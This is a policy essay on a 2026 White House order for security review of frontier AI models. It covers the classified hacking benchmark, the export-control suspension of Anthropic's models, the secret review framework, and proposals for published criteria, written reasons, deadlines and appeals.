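Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, officials develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government early access to these models. They also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, who can use a model before everyone else and fix the weaknesses it finds.

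The 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. Just Security warns that the order doesn't limit how long the next stage can last, and that the government and a developer could restrict a model to a small group indefinitely.

The order states, in a sentence meant to calm fears of licensing, that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or any other compulsory permission to develop or release a model. Officials still have their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them.

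Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The next day Amodei published his essay calling for mandatory tests. On 12 June the department, citing national security, used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not reliably tell who was a foreign national. According to news reports, the government and a company using the models had found a way round some of the models' safeguards.

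Later that month OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of American companies, apparently at the government's request. Ball concluded that the voluntary programme had become an involuntary licence. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, agrees that the export controls changed what "voluntary" meant. A developer that has seen the government take a rival's model off the market will find it hard to refuse a request for early access.

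The administration had serious security reasons. A model that finds flaws in hospital software faster than engineers can repair them could do great harm in its first days on the market. If officials knew how to get round Fable's safeguards, a detailed public explanation might have helped others to do it. Ball, who worked in the White House before the dispute, accepts that these dangers are real. (He notes that his essay does not represent the views of OpenAI, one of the companies affected.)

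His main complaint is that even the administration had no standard. Officials without one will keep refusing, because they cannot tell when a model is safe enough. He adds that to improve a model's safeguards, developers need to see how large numbers of people use it, and that limiting the best models to a few powerful organisations is itself dangerous.

Some critics had the opposite objection to the order. According to another article in Just Security, its main flaw is that it is voluntary, so a developer that is reckless or controlled by a foreign adversary can stay out. The events of June showed that the government could stop two cooperative American companies, but that is little evidence of how it would deal with an uncooperative one.

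### Who could read the rules

The administration finished its review framework on 1 August, the internal deadline, but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

*The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House gave selected technology companies a preview of the framework in August, but generally left out smaller and open-source developers. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, asked the White House to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described it as in effect a licensing system. Outsiders could not be sure which models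 the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether developers could still share models with foreign governments.

The order's wording gives limited support for this secrecy. It calls for a classified benchmark, but not for a classified framework for working with developers.

Seeing the rules early could give a developer a large advantage. Suppose the framework requires a monitoring system that takes four months to build. A developer that reads this in August can be ready in December, but a competitor that first hears of it then will not be ready until April. If the framework covers only models as capable as today's best, most small developers will not need to comply yet. Seeing the rules early matters much more to a start-up or open-weight developer close to the frontier, which cannot plan for a threshold it has not seen.

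The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a secret review also fails in its main purpose, to give people a reason to trust a model. People may suspect that the government approved or refused a model because the company has friends or enemies in the White House, and nobody outside can check whether the evaluators were competent. The institute accepts that some details should stay classified because they could help attackers, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one.

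Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics foresaw part of this on the day of the order. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), he welcomed the order's rejection of mandatory licensing but warned that classified benchmarks and official discretion could favour established firms and give future administrations too much leverage over developers.

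### Whether this was capture

The shorter review comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard. The limit fell from 90 days to 30, some industry officials had lobbied for 14, and calls from technology leaders reportedly stopped the first signing. But nobody has shown that 90 days would have served the public better. Testers might need that long to learn how a model behaves with new tools, or they might find most of the serious problems in the first month. If this was capture, companies used it to weaken a check on themselves, as most of the experts in the 2024 interviews had feared, rather than to seek strict rules that would keep others out.

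The secret preview gave large companies an advantage, but no published evidence shows that they asked for the secrecy. Officials may have invited these companies because their models worried the government most.

Incumbents were also the firms that the government held back. Ball points out that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors match it. Suppose a model cost $2 billion to train and earns $400 million a month, after running costs, for six months. It brings in $2.4 billion, a profit of $400 million. If officials delay its release by one month and competitors still match it on the original date, it earns for only five months and makes no profit. Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore unlikely to have designed this system.

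Established firms do not all have the same interests, however. While Fable 5 was unavailable, Anthropic's customers could turn to OpenAI or Google. A rule with no published criteria can therefore favour whichever large company has the best relations with officials at the time. Large customers can gain too, since a big bank that becomes a trusted partner can repair its systems while a small one waits for access. The June order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate, but it gives them no right to be chosen as trusted partners.

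### Criteria, reasons, deadlines and appeals

Publishing the criteria would do the most to reduce this advantage, and a regulator could do so without revealing the test. It could announce that it restricts any model able to break into a well-defended company network without human help, but keep the test network and its flaws secret. Developers could then estimate early whether the rule covers them. The criteria would need regular revision. Ball expected that a standard written in June might be irrelevant by September. The regulator should tell every developer about each change on the same day.

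Choosing trusted partners requires criteria too. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish these criteria and for federally funded research centres to check the government's evaluation standards. These centres handle classified material for the government but are not part of an agency, so they could catch mistakes without making the tests public. They would do less to limit AI companies' influence if they also depended on those companies for money or computing power.

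Written reasons for a refusal would help the developer fix its model and help a court check whether officials had followed their own rules. National security does not always prevent officials from giving reasons. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order to sell its wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. A federal appeals court held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence against it and to reply. An AI developer could receive similar treatment, with a classified annex for a lawyer who has a security clearance.

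The government should also explain its approvals. A company approved on weak evidence has no reason to complain, and its competitors cannot complain about a decision they know nothing about. A short public notice naming the model, the standard applied and any conditions would help outsiders see if officials treated similar models differently.

Deadlines limit how long officials can hold a model without deciding. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes mandatory review in which each decision to block or release a model is temporary and reversible. An official could then approve a model without promising that it will always be safe, or restrict it without permanently barring it from sale.

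A deadline for evaluating models works only if the agency has enough staff to meet it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework that would require a CAISI evaluation before release, but let the developer go ahead if CAISI did not finish in time. Officials could instead be allowed to extend the period once, if they publish the reason and show that they have started the tests. This would prevent developers from getting a model through simply by submitting it in a busy month, without letting the agency delay it indefinitely.

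An *appeal* is the hardest of these safeguards to add to the present system. The June order states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. If the directive against Anthropic rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law on export controls, the company could not have used the ordinary procedure for challenging an agency's decision, because the Act exempts export controls from that procedure. The company could still have brought constitutional claims, but these are slower and harder to win. A developer may also prefer not to sue officials who will review its next model.

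Congress could create a right of appeal in law, as the FRONTIER Act does for its suspension orders. The appeal would have to be quick to help a developer with only a few months' lead. A small panel with security clearances and its own technical advisers could review the evidence within two weeks, and a court could consider the case afterwards. The panel should also hear appeals from developers that officials have never contacted. The companies left out of the August preview had received no decision, so an appeal open only to firms that had been refused would not have helped them.
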